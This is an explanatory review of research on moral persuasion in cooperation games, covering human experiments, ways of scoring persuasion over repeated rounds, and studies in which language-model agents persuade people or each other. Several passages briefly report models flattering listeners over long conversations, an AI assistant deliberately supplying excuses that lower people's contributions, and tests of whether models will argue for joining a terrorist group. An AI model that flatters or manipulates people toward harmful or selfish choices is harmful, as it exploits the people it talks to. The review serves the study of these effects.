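# Moral persuasion by language-model agents: measured effects on cooperation and the limits of the evidence

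## Moral appeals, group games and language-model agents

Moral persuasion is the attempt to change someone's behavior by appealing to right and wrong, without offering a reward or threatening a penalty. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and respond with text, can now take part in games and simulations. Researchers have therefore begun making moral appeals to these models and having the models make them to people and to one another. They are most interested in cooperation, meaning whether the recipient gives something up to benefit others.

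A language-model agent is a language model that a researcher has given a role. It receives a record of what has happened so far and chooses actions or sends messages. The persuader sends the appeal, and the target is the party whose behaviour the researchers measure. Either can be a person or an agent. The appeal may be an argument, a particular choice of words, or a story that the target reads before acting, such as a fable about neighbours who share a well. Giving an agent a story to see whether its choices change is called narrative priming.

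### The two games

Most of these experiments use a social dilemma, where each party gains by holding back but all do better if all contribute. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

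The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player starts a round with an endowment, puts some of it into a common pool and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + multiplier × total contributions / group size

According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), this game is a dilemma when the multiplier is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players. Each token put in the pool then increases the group's total payoff but returns less than its value to the player who gave it.

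In a game with four players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5, a token put in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, and each player receives a quarter of that, 0.375. The giver loses 0.625 and the other three gain 1.125 between them. Everyone ends with 10 tokens if nobody gives, and with 15 if everyone gives everything. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with 11.25 each and the fourth with 21.25. A player who gives everything while the other three give nothing ends with 3.75.

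A player loses 0.625 on each token given, however much the others give, so learning that the others are generous should not lead a purely selfish player to give anything. (The collective-risk game is different in this respect, because a group that misses a threshold will probably lose what its members kept.) Real people, however, usually begin repeated games by giving a substantial amount, then give less and less as the rounds go by.

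### Changing beliefs and changing values

Moral framing means presenting a choice in terms of duty, fairness, harm or responsibility without changing the payoffs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives an example using the numbers above. The neutral version names the game as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and lets the agent cooperate or defect. In the moral version, the agent may "cooperate fairly with the other person" or "exploit the other person for personal gain", for the same points. The moral version also omits the name of the game. Language models were presumably trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, including the textbook case for defecting, so extra cooperation under the moral wording could come partly from the missing name.

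An appeal can change a target's beliefs about the payoffs, either how much good a contribution does or how much the other players are likely to give. It can also change what economists call preferences, meaning how the target values the same payoffs. A player whose preferences change still expects to lose 0.625 on every token but now thinks the loss is worth bearing. The two kinds of change should develop differently over time, because players can check a belief that others will be generous against the next round's results.

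Changing only a game's name does not reliably change how much people cooperate. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), 188 participants in Zurich played public goods games under the title Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or Game. They gave more under the Community title than under the Wall Street title over ten repeated rounds, but not when making a one-off contribution. The paper also tabulates eleven earlier experiments with similar labels. Across them, cooperation under a community label ranged from 34.6 percentage points higher to 8.9 points lower, and the effects were generally weaker in groups than in pairs. In one of these experiments, the label had no effect when players moved in turn, which suggests that it had changed what people expected of each other rather than their values.

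### Moral messages between people

Explicit moral messages have a somewhat larger effect. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, had 320 Berkeley students play 20 rounds of a two-person public goods game, with a new partner from a group of eight in each round. Every player received 10 points a round, and the multiplier was 1.4, so players got back 0.7 points for each point they contributed. After round 10, all eight members of a group saw the same message, which a computer had picked at random from five.

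One message defined a moral action by the Golden Rule, as treating others the way you would like them to treat you. Another defined it in utilitarian terms, as maximising the sum of everyone's payoffs. Both added that acting accordingly meant giving all 10 points. A third suggested giving everything but offered no moral reason. The fourth explained that in game theory rational, self-regarding players maximise their own payoffs and would give 0, and the fifth was blank. The changes in average contributions, in points out of 10, were these:

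| Message | Round 11 minus round 10 | Rounds 11–20 minus rounds 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Plain suggestion | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Self-interest | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |

Contributions in the Golden Rule groups rose from 1.11 points to 4.38 in a single round. Contributions also rose by half a point among people who saw a blank screen, apparently because the game had paused and restarted. With that half point subtracted from each increase, the plain suggestion still produced about half of the Golden Rule increase and about 70% of the utilitarian one. Much of the immediate effect therefore did not depend on moral content. The moral content had a clearer effect over the whole second half of the game, when contributions fell as usual after the plain suggestion but held up after the two moral messages. Both differences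 were statistically significant.

The moral groups kept up a high average contribution only because they gave so much in the first few rounds after the message. By the last rounds, they no longer gave significantly more than the other groups.

One reason may be that a player in this game can respond to a stingy partner only by giving less. In a second experiment, with 136 students, Dal Bó and Dal Bó let players give up a quarter of a point to take one point from their partner after seeing the partner's contribution. The Golden Rule message immediately raised contributions by 3.11 points, about as much as before, but in round 20 they were still 1.93 points above their round-10 level. After a blank message, contributions fell by 0.26 points over the same rounds. Players could punish from the start, yet contributions still declined as usual in the first ten rounds, so neither the threat of punishment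 nor the message was enough on its own to sustain higher contributions.

Two more experiments were designed to separate beliefs from preferences. In one, the computer drew each person's message individually, and players knew that a partner had at most an even chance of having seen the same one. The Golden Rule jump shrank to 1.52 points, so part of the original effect depended on expecting others to have seen the appeal too. In the other, some players knew for certain that their partner had seen a blank message. Those who had themselves read the Golden Rule still raised their contributions by 2.10 points, against 0.26 for those who had read nothing. Dal Bó and Dal Bó interpret this as a change in preferences, which is probably right in part. But neither experiment included the plain suggestion, so some of the 2.10 points may be compliance. Oddly, the jump was larger when the partner had certainly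 not seen the message than when the partner might have, but the two figures are hard to compare because the experiment with the larger jump had only one round after the message.

Asking people what is morally right can increase giving and cooperation, even when nobody tells them the answer. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019) asked people, just before they chose, what they thought was the morally right thing to do, or what they thought their society considered morally right. In a dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, average giving rose from 21.2% of the sum to 30.6%. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation rose from 32.9% to 48.0%.

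The same team tested whether similar questions affected real donations. Workers on an online platform had earned 50 cents for a survey and could give some of it to one of two charities. Donations to Emergency, which treats war victims, rose from 11.7% of the fee to 17.9%, and donations to a fund for victims of the 2016 Nice attack rose from 16.6% to 26.1%. Across both charities, donations rose by about 44%, though this was between two and four cents a person.

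The question also had some influence on the next decision. People who had answered it before one dictator game gave 25.5% in a second one a few minutes later, against 18.0% for those who had not. The carry-over was weaker when the second game was of a different kind, and was significant only when the four comparisons were pooled. Capraro and colleagues gave no feedback between the two decisions, whereas, as they point out, Dal Bó and Dal Bó's players saw results after every round. Contributions in round 15 of a repeated game reflect both the message and four rounds of partners' behaviour since, and a simple average cannot separate the two effects. Capraro and colleagues concede that people may have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

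### Stories that excuse and stories that raise responsibility

Moral talk can also make people less generous. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, offer a theory that covers both directions. They define a moral narrative as any news, story, experience or rule of thumb that can alter beliefs about the trade-off between private benefit and social cost. It does not have to be true. In their model a person does the decent thing when

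v × e − c/β + μ × (gain in reputation) > 0

Here e is the good the act does for others, v is how much the person cares about that good, and c is the personal cost. β stands for self-control and lies between 0 and 1, so that temptation makes the cost feel larger. μ is the weight the person puts on looking good to others or to themselves. Suppose v is 10, c is 6, β is 1 and the reputation term is worth 1. This person acts whenever e is above 0.5. A story that lowers their estimate of e from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to stop the act without changing their values.

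Excusing narratives lower e by playing down the harm ("collateral damage"), blaming the victim, denying responsibility (somebody else would do it anyway) or invoking a higher loyalty. Responsibility-raising narratives raise e by prompting listeners to consider how they would feel in the other person's place or what would happen if everyone did the same. Bénabou and colleagues contrast both with imperatives, which are commands given without reasons and work only if the listener trusts whoever issues them.

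In the theory, an excuse also protects the reputation of the person who acts on it, which gives selfish people a motive to pass it on. Where decent behaviour is the default, people share only excuses, because a reminder to do right would change nobody's conduct, but they share both excuses and reminders where selfishness is the default.

Hillenbrand and Verrina (2022), in *The asymmetric effect of narratives on prosocial behavior*, tested the central prediction in a dictator game with 10 points. The narratives were reasons that earlier participants had written for their own choice to split the points equally or keep them all. All participants also saw the same chart of how much people usually give, so the narratives gave them no new information about that. Reasons for sharing clearly raised average giving online, from 3.28 to 3.99 points, while the increase in the laboratory, from 2.76 to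 3.23, was marginally significant. Reasons for keeping everything did not change average giving in either setting.

That asymmetry counts against the simple version of the theory. The selfish reasons made keeping everything seem more acceptable to people who judged the choice, but they did not make people do it. Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that people may not follow a selfish story because doing so would make them look easily led. Their positive stories worked mainly on people whom a questionnaire had classed as selfish, whereas in the two-type model of Bénabou and colleagues the selfish type never gives, whatever the story.

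### Four routes to a target

With language-model agents, a researcher can write the appeal into the instructions that set out the agent's role and situation before it acts. The appeal then has no visible persuader with motives to doubt. The nearest counterpart in human experiments is Dal Bó and Dal Bó's message from the experimenter's computer. Backmann and colleagues use this method, giving their agents a social dilemma either in neutral form or in a specific setting, such as one where the agents are two rival AI companies deciding whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. Unlike the neutral version, such a setting includes users who could be harmed, so it changes e in the formula above as well as the vocabulary.

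Another agent can also send the appeal as a message during play. The target's response may then depend on who sent the message and what the sender stands to gain, especially when the sender shares in the pool. The human evidence above does not cover this case. Hillenbrand and Verrina's stories came from strangers with no stake in the reader's choice, and Dal Bó and Dal Bó left moral messages between players to later research.

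An agent can also influence another by example, without words. In the study by Backmann and colleagues, agents exchange no messages, but each learns after every round what the other did. In the main experiments, the other player either always cooperated or always defected. Seeing a partner cooperate may change the target's idea of what is proper, but it certainly changes what the target can expect from that partner, which gives the target a non-moral reason to cooperate with the partner or exploit it.

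In a live conversation, the persuader can answer objections and fit the argument to the listener. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had people in small groups pledge tokens in a collective-risk game, chat with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then confirm or revise the pledge. In some groups the assistant argued for giving, and in others it supplied excuses of the kind Bénabou and colleagues describe. When the personalised assistant argued for giving, it appealed to duty and collective care with people whose questionnaire answers marked them as cooperative, and to personal gain with individualists, so only some of its arguments were moral persuasion.

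## How persuasion is counted over repeated rounds

When a game lasts several rounds, a target can start cooperating after an appeal, stop a round later and then start again. Researchers have to decide which of these moments to count, and their choice can change the result a lot. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen language models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. None of the tests is a cooperation game, but experiments on cooperation use many of the same kinds of score.

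### Ten invented targets

In this hypothetical example, ten targets play five rounds of a social dilemma in which each either cooperates or defects. Four cooperate at the start, and a persuader makes a moral appeal before every round. In the control condition, ten other targets, four of whom cooperate at the start, play without appeals. A switch is a move from defecting to cooperating, and a lapse is the reverse.

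| Round | Appeals: switches | Appeals: lapses | Appeals: cooperators | Control: switches | Control: lapses | Control: cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher could describe these data in at least four ways:

| Measure | Appeals | Control | Difference |
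|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to cooperation | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Average cooperation rate, rounds 1–5 | 52% | 28% | 24 points |
| Cooperation rate in round 5 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Change from the start to round 5 | 0 points | −20 points | 20 points |

Four of the ten targets cooperated at the end, the same number as at the start. The count of nine "persuasions" is correct, but a reader who saw only that figure would probably think that nearly all the targets ended up cooperating. The appeals still seem to have helped, because cooperation in the control condition fell by half. A before-and-after comparison without that control would suggest that the appeals had no effect.

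### Attempts and techniques

The persuader's behavior is the easiest thing to count. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which one language model is instructed to convince a simulated person of a statement. A third model reads the conversation and counts the persuader's latest message as an attempt if its apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

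attempt rate = messages labelled as attempts / all persuader messages, including refusals

Kowal and colleagues deliberately measured how often models tried to persuade, not how often they succeeded. They wanted to know whether models would argue for things like joining a terrorist group, and an argument that fails with one listener may work with another. An attempt rate suits that question, but it does not measure whether anybody became more cooperative.

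The labels are also somewhat uncertain. On a sample chosen to include difficult cases, the labelling model's labels matched the majority view of human annotators 84% of the time. Kowal and colleagues also had five different models label the same conversations about clearly harmful topics. Depending on the labelling model, 56% to 65% of opening messages counted as attempts with one simulated listener, and 57% to 74% with another. Judging how hard a persuader was trying was much less reliable. With GPT-4o as the persuader, accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 degrees.

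A longer test would also give the same persuader a lower attempt rate. Over ten turns, the models attempted persuasion less often as they drifted onto side topics or began to flatter the listener, so Kowal and colleagues made three turns their standard.

Other researchers count persuasion techniques. In *ElecTwit*, Bao (2026) simulated elections on a social media platform with two candidates and 16 voters, all of them language-model agents. A separate model then labelled each post and comment with any of 25 techniques it found, such as appeals to credibility or emotion. Across eleven simulations, it applied 125,254 labels to about 43,000 posts and comments, or nearly three per message.

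Gemini 2.5 Flash collected the most labels, but Bao cautions that a higher total mainly reflects more activity on the platform, since most messages received at least one label whichever model wrote them. Label totals were also a poor predictor of who won. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran against GPT-4.1-mini in six elections that differed only in their random starting conditions. It again collected more labels, but each model won two elections and the other two were ties. Six elections are too few to rule out some advantage. Dividing by the number of messages would remove the effect of activity, but a message that combined five weak techniques would still score higher than a message with one good argument.

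Some scores that sound like outcomes describe only the persuader. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, a persuader tries to talk a reluctant target into accepting a harmless request, and a judge model rates how effective the attempt was. Whether the target accepts is not part of the score.

Even when a score depends on the target, it can reflect both the persuader's ability and its willingness to try. In another test, the persuader had to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued as asked, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Presumably few models would refuse to argue for sharing, but refusals could matter more in experiments where the persuader has to supply excuses for selfishness. A low score there might mean only that the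 model declined.

### Switches after an appeal

The persuasion count moves from the persuader to the target:

persuasion count = number of times a target that defected in the previous round cooperates after an appeal

This total can never fall, because lapses are not subtracted from it. It also includes every switch by the same target, so a target that switches in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and lapses in between adds three. The nine switches in the invented example could have come from as few as six targets, at most four of which were still cooperating at the end.

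A better persuader can therefore get a lower count. If all six original defectors had switched to cooperating in round 1 and nobody had lapsed, everyone would have cooperated for the whole game, but the count would have been only six.

One remedy is to count a target as persuaded only if the change lasts. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) describes such a procedure for opinions. An agent states its view, reads either persuasive or control content, and states its view again. It then goes through eight unrelated questions and answers before the researchers ask for its view a final time. They define susceptibility as the share of trials in which the change persists. In a game, a researcher could count each target once, and only if it still cooperated a fixed number of rounds later.

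Some targets would have switched even without an appeal. The example had five switches in the control condition, and subtracting them from the nine with appeals leaves four. But the two counts are not quite comparable, because a target that already cooperates cannot switch. Adding up the defectors at the start of each round gives 24 opportunities to switch with appeals and 34 in the control condition, so defectors switched 38% of the time with appeals and 15% without.

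Counting opportunities matters most after round 1. From then on, defectors switched to cooperation in 5 of 18 opportunities with appeals and 4 of 28 without, so the rate was about twice as high with appeals even though the number of switches was nearly the same. Cooperators lapsed 35% of the time with appeals and 44% without. If these were real data, they would suggest that appeals were better at persuading defectors to cooperate than at keeping cooperators from lapsing, although the numbers are far too small to be confident.

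Even without a control group, the right baseline for a persuasion rate is sometimes above zero. In the second experiment of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader tried to change a target's choice between policy proposals by revealing information about them. The researchers calculated that revealing six of the nine pieces of information at random would change a perfectly rational target's choice about 7.5% of the time. They also excluded people whose first choice did not fit their assigned preferences. Otherwise, a person who corrected an earlier mistake could have been counted as persuaded.

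### Comparing before and after

Two further measures come from Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, an early study in which one language model tried to change another's decisions in moral dilemmas. The decision change rate is the share of dilemmas in which the target chooses a different action after the conversation:

decision change rate = dilemmas with a changed decision / all dilemmas

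The change in action likelihood is meant to pick up smaller movements. The researchers put the same dilemma to the target several times and take the share of answers that favour an action as its likelihood. They do this before and after the conversation, and then average the size of the difference:

change in action likelihood = average of | likelihood after − likelihood before |

If an agent keeps a promise in nine out of ten answers before the conversation and six out of ten afterwards, the change is 0.3. The decision change rate would not count this shift, because the agent still usually keeps the promise.

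Neither formula records the direction of a change. This is not a problem for the decision change rate in Huang and colleagues' set-up, because there were only two possible actions and the persuader always argued for the one the target had not chosen. But in a game where the persuader always urges cooperation, a cooperator who defects after the appeal would raise the rate just as much as a defector who cooperates. Of the ten invented targets, four cooperate at the start and four in round 5. The decision change rate between those two points could range from 0%, if the same four cooperate both times, to 80%, if no target does.

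Another weakness of the change in action likelihood is that the vertical bars make it an absolute value, so random increases and decreases never cancel out. If an agent picks each action half the time and a conversation has no effect on it, the expected change with ten answers before and ten after is still about 0.18. Researchers need to take the same measure in conversations without a moral appeal to know how much of a result is noise.

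Keeping the sign solves part of this. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the persuader then takes the opposite side. The measure is

persuasion delta = (belief after − belief before) × s

where s is 1 if the person started at 50 or below, so that the persuader argues for the statement, and −1 if the person started above 50. Positive values mean movement in the persuader's direction.

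But random variation can look like persuasion, because the first answer determines the persuader's side. Someone with no firm view might say 40 or 60 on any occasion, and the delta is +20 whether they go from 40 to 60 or from 60 to 40. This is regression to the mean, in which a person's unusually high or low first answer tends to be followed by one closer to their average. A control group would show the same drift, so subtracting its average delta would remove it.

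The same experiment includes a new rating after every message from the persuader, which shows whether a belief rose and then fell back. Frequent questions may affect the answers, however, since people who have just stated a position sometimes stick to it.

Persuasion is also hard to measure in targets that already agree. If nine targets out of ten cooperate at the start, even a perfect appeal can raise cooperation by only 10 percentage points. In one of their tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction. On a five-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 scores 1, while a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.25. This makes targets with different starting points easier to compare, but it gives a single step from 4 to 5 the same score as a move from 1 to 5. Targets that start at 5 still cannot show a positive effect.

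### Contributions in each round

In a public goods game, a researcher can measure the amount given instead of counting converts:

contribution rate = total contributed / total that could have been contributed

For targets that either cooperate or defect, this measure is the same as the cooperation rate. It falls when targets lapse, so it summarizes what the group received much better than a persuasion count does. However, it doesn't show timing. The ten targets average 52% with 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4 cooperators over five rounds, and they would have the same average with 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The effect fades in the first sequence and grows in the second, which is an important difference for anyone who wants to sustain cooperation.

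Comparing each round with the same round of the control condition keeps the timing:

difference in round t = contribution rate with appeals in round t − control rate in round t

In the example, the differences are 30, 30, 20, 20 and 20 points, an average of 24. These differences also account for the usual decline in giving. If the two conditions had started at different levels, a researcher could subtract the starting difference as well. Making more comparisons raises the probability of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 23% probability of producing at least one. Contributions in successive rounds are related, so the exact figure will be different, but the risk still rises with the number of tests.

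The last-round difference is this comparison for the final round. It often does not measure whether an effect lasts, although people tend to read it that way. If the persuader makes an appeal before every round, the last round shows how targets respond to their fifth appeal. To find out what remains without the persuader, the researcher has to stop the appeals and let the game continue. The last round may also be unusual, because players who know the game is ending have no future cooperation to protect. It is also only one round, and the 20-point difference in the example comes from two targets.

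Møller and colleagues also measured how far players changed their pledges after talking to the AI assistant:

within-round revision = final contribution − initial pledge

The revision seems to be the most direct evidence of the conversation's effect, since it follows immediately and concerns the same decision, but some people will change a number whenever they have a second chance. The control condition cannot show how many, because its players chose only once. Møller and colleagues had to enter those players' revisions as zero in the analysis of the first round. The comparison with players who read a fixed message is cleaner, since those players also pledged, read and then reconsidered.

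Revisions can shrink even when an appeal keeps working. Suppose a player would give 4 tokens without the assistant. In round 1 the player pledges 4, then raises the pledge to 6 after the conversation. In round 2 the player pledges 6 before the conversation and keeps it at 6 afterward. The revision has fallen from +2 to 0, but the player is still giving 2 extra tokens. The revision is therefore best read alongside the round-by-round comparison with the control condition, where the extra tokens would show up in both rounds.

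### Influence from other targets

Targets in a group also react to each other. Suppose four switch in round 1 because of an appeal, and two more switch in round 2 because they just saw seven players cooperate. The persuasion count includes all six as the persuader's. Comparing whole groups with and without appeals gives the total effect of introducing them, which is often what matters in practice, but it does not show how much of that effect came from the words.

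*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed language-model agents in networks of 18 to 42 members, with links copied from real Twitter accounts. The agents could post, comment and repost for ten rounds. Either one agent argued for a policy, such as a carbon tax, or two agents argued opposite sides. The study measured opinions, so its results do not directly concern cooperation.

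After each round, every target faced a question with seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers used the probability that the model assigned to each option, and not just the most likely answer:

stance = sum over the seven options of p(k) × (k − 1) / 6

Here k is the option's number and p(k) is its probability. The stance runs from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). An agent split evenly between option 4 ("neutral") and option 5 ("lean to agree") has a stance of 0.58.

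In these repeated measurements, with two competing persuaders and GPT-4o as the model, 57.8% of targets wavered, starting near the middle and then changing direction at least twice. That was about three times the share with one persuader. A count of successes could credit each reversal to one side or the other and so overstate persuasion. Counting the targets that announced a change of mind would have understated it, because only 0.18% of targets' messages stated a reversal and 12.4% a softening.

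To trace influence, the researchers logged everything that each target saw. They distinguished posts that came directly from a persuader from material that another target had passed on, and estimated

change in stance in a round = constant + sum of (effect per exposure × number of exposures) + error

with a separate effect for each kind of exposure. When two persuaders competed, each post that a target saw directly went with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0055 towards the persuader who supported the policy, or 0.0037 to 0.0069 towards the opponent, depending on the model. Targets saw roughly 50 direct posts from each side, so over ten rounds the shifts add up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. Second-hand exposure to the opponent's position added up to between 0.015 and 0.053. That is much less, but it came from agents with no instructions to persuade anyone.

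The researchers acknowledge that these are associations. An agent whose stance is already moving may follow or repost different accounts, which changes what it sees next. The researchers therefore froze the available posts before the targets acted in each round, so that targets could not respond to one another within a round. They also checked the results while controlling for each target's previous stance, which helps account for regression to the mean. The direct effects persisted in every version, but the second-hand effects depended more on the choice of controls.

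The method was less successful with a single persuader. More than half of the GPT-4o targets moved towards the persuader and ended up on its side, but the number of posts they had seen barely predicted their movement from one round to the next. Perhaps the targets saw such similar streams of posts that the analysis could not tell them apart.

The researchers also ran no network without a persuader, so it is hard to know how far the agents would have drifted without one. They assigned each agent's starting stance according to its position in the network. When two persuaders competed, average stances ended close to the answer the model gives when asked about the policy in isolation, so some of the apparent persuasion may have been agents returning to that default.

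### When appeals are repeated

So far the example has treated every appeal as equally likely to work. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance*, drop that assumption in a mathematical model of a public goods game. Some players in the model contribute, some defect, and some are guides, who contribute and also pay a small cost to persuade defectors. The guides approach a defector one at a time in random order and stop as soon as one of them succeeds. The chance that the k-th attempt works, given that the earlier ones failed, is

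p(k) = α^(k−1) × β, up to a maximum of 1

β is the chance of success on the first attempt. If α is above 1, each failed attempt makes the next more likely to work, and Wang and colleagues call the population persuasion-prone. If α is below 1, repeated attempts meet growing resistance, and the population is persuasion-averse. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n))

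The value of α can make a large difference. With five guides, a β of 0.3 and an α of 1.3, the chance of success rises from 30% on the first attempt to 86% on the fifth, and the guides persuade the defector 99% of the time. If α is 0.2 instead, the chance drops to 6% on the second attempt, and the guides persuade the defector only 35% of the time, compared with 30% for the first attempt alone.

In Wang and colleagues' model, strategies that earn more become more common over time. In groups of six with a multiplier of 3 and a β of only 0.1, everyone ended up defecting when α was 1.6. When α was 2, cooperation could reach 98.9% if there were enough guides at the start. This second result is fragile, because cooperation usually stayed low at low β in a finite population of 100 with some random changes of strategy. In persuasion-averse populations, the success of the first attempt mattered most.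 If that success was small, cooperation collapsed even when the aversion was weak.

In the model, a high contribution rate can also exist without lasting change. The population in the cooperative state consists of guides and defectors, and the defectors contribute because guides persuade them again in every game. A persuasion count would therefore keep growing with every game.

Wang and colleagues used no experimental data. Aversion in their model is mild, since a failed appeal can make the next one less likely to succeed but can never turn a cooperator into a defector. Real lapses after repeated moral appeals might come partly from irritation with the persuader, which the model excludes.

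Estimating α from an experiment would be hard because differences between targets can look like persuasion aversion. Suppose half the targets have a 60% chance of agreeing to any appeal and the other half a 10% chance, and these chances never change. The first appeal persuades 35% of the targets. Fewer of those who remain are easily persuaded, so the second appeal persuades 25% of them, and the third persuades 18% of those still left. It would be more convincing to randomly assign targets to receive one, two or three appeals before a single measured choice, because each group would contain about the same mixture of people or agents.

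### How many independent observations there are

In the invented example, ten targets make five choices each, giving 50 choices per condition, of which 26 are cooperative with appeals and 14 without. These choices are not independent, because a target's choice in round 3 depends heavily on its choice in round 2. A standard test that treated all 50 as independent would give a p-value of about 0.01, which most researchers would call significant. If each target played separately, there are ten independent units per condition, and comparing only their final choices, four cooperators against two, gives a p-value of 0.63. If all ten played in the same group and watched each other, there is one independent unit per condition, and no statistical test can separate the effect of the appeals from other differences between the two groups.

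Statisticians often use a simple approximation for members of the same group:

effective number of observations = number of people / (1 + (group size − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With 250 people in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the data carry about as much information as 114 independent people would.

Møller and colleagues assigned whole groups to conditions. They used the group as the unit of analysis when testing group success, but the individual decision when testing average contributions. Using individual decisions is reasonable in the first round, before players have seen what the others do, but less so in later rounds. In its more demanding analyses, *Belief Cascades* addresses this problem by calculating uncertainty from differences between whole simulations.

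Language models make it easy to generate more data without adding much information. One test in the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues has 1,320 outputs per model, produced by combining 120 questions with eleven persuasion strategies. They treated the question as the unit and kept its eleven outputs together when calculating uncertainty. In another test, persuaders tried to get two simulated people to eat less meat, in 80 conversations per model. The combined score was fairly reliable, but the two simulated people's rankings of the persuaders had a correlation of −0.30. More conversations with the same two would have made the average more precise but given little information about how a third would respond.

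## Moral wording and stories placed in an agent's instructions

In the simplest experiments, researchers put the moral appeal in the prompt, the text an agent receives before it acts, and compare its choices with those of agents given a different prompt. These experiments are cheap to run and often show large effects, but the effects are hard to interpret because developers train language models to follow instructions in the prompt.

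### Contracts, privacy and household cleaner

In MoralSim, a set of experiments by Backmann and colleagues, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game with one other player, in a neutral version or in one of three moral settings. In Contractual Reporting, two business partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. In Privacy Protection, two rival AI companies can train on private data, or withhold money from a fund that protects users' privacy. In Green Production, two makers of household cleaner can use a cheaper but harmful formula, or withhold money from a shared plant that makes an ingredient safe.

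The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs in all three settings. If there are 88 customers in a month and both companies respect privacy, they get 44 each. If only one violates it, the violator gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both violate it, the scandal leaves them with 30 each.

The other player either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the runs, an agent that earned less than 20 in any round went bankrupt and the game ended. Two games, four versions, two opponents and the presence or absence of this survival condition make 32 combinations, and each of nine models played every combination five times.

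In the prisoner's dilemma, the morality score is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated. In the public goods game, it is the contribution rate. The table gives average scores in percent for the neutral version, then for the three moral settings combined. The columns for the separate games are averages of the detailed scores that Backmann and colleagues report.

| Model | Both games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
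|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 → 76 | 34 → 57 | 32 → 95 |
| GPT-4o | 20 → 68 | 8 → 50 | 32 → 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 → 56 | 21 → 38 | 47 → 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 → 49 | 16 → 24 | 24 → 73 |
| o3-mini | 20 → 47 | 33 → 16 | 7 → 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 → 30 | 2 → 5 | 34 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 → 23 | 9 → 13 | 3 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 → 15 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 → 8 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 15 |

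Every model scored higher overall in the moral settings, by about 25 points on average. Most of the increase came from the public goods game, where the average rose from 20% to 60%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average rose only from 14% to 23%, and o3-mini cooperated half as often as it did in the neutral version.

Backmann and colleagues offer two reasons why agents cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow partial contributions, and its prompt has to list defection as one of two options, which may make defection look legitimate. When they counted only full contributions in the public goods game, GPT-4o's score dropped a lot but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama hardly changed, so partial contributions are not the whole explanation.

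The public goods prompts also give the agent a target amount. In the privacy setting, for example, the agent receives a notice that it must pay 93 this month to protect users. The contract requires the agent to report exactly what it earned. An agent that contributes the full amount is meeting a requirement stated in the prompt, so part of the 40-point increase could be compliance.

It is also doubtful whether contributing in these games is cooperation in the usual sense. In all three moral settings the multiplier is 1, so the two players together get back only what they paid in. If one pays 93 and the other nothing, each receives 46.5, and the first player has given the second 46.5. Backmann and colleagues call a multiplier of 1 a degenerate case because contributions no longer benefit the group, though a contributor may still be keeping a promise or protecting outsiders. If the neutral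 game used a higher multiplier, the moral versions changed the payoffs as well as the wording. The prisoner's dilemma results are therefore better evidence about moral framing, and they show a much weaker effect.

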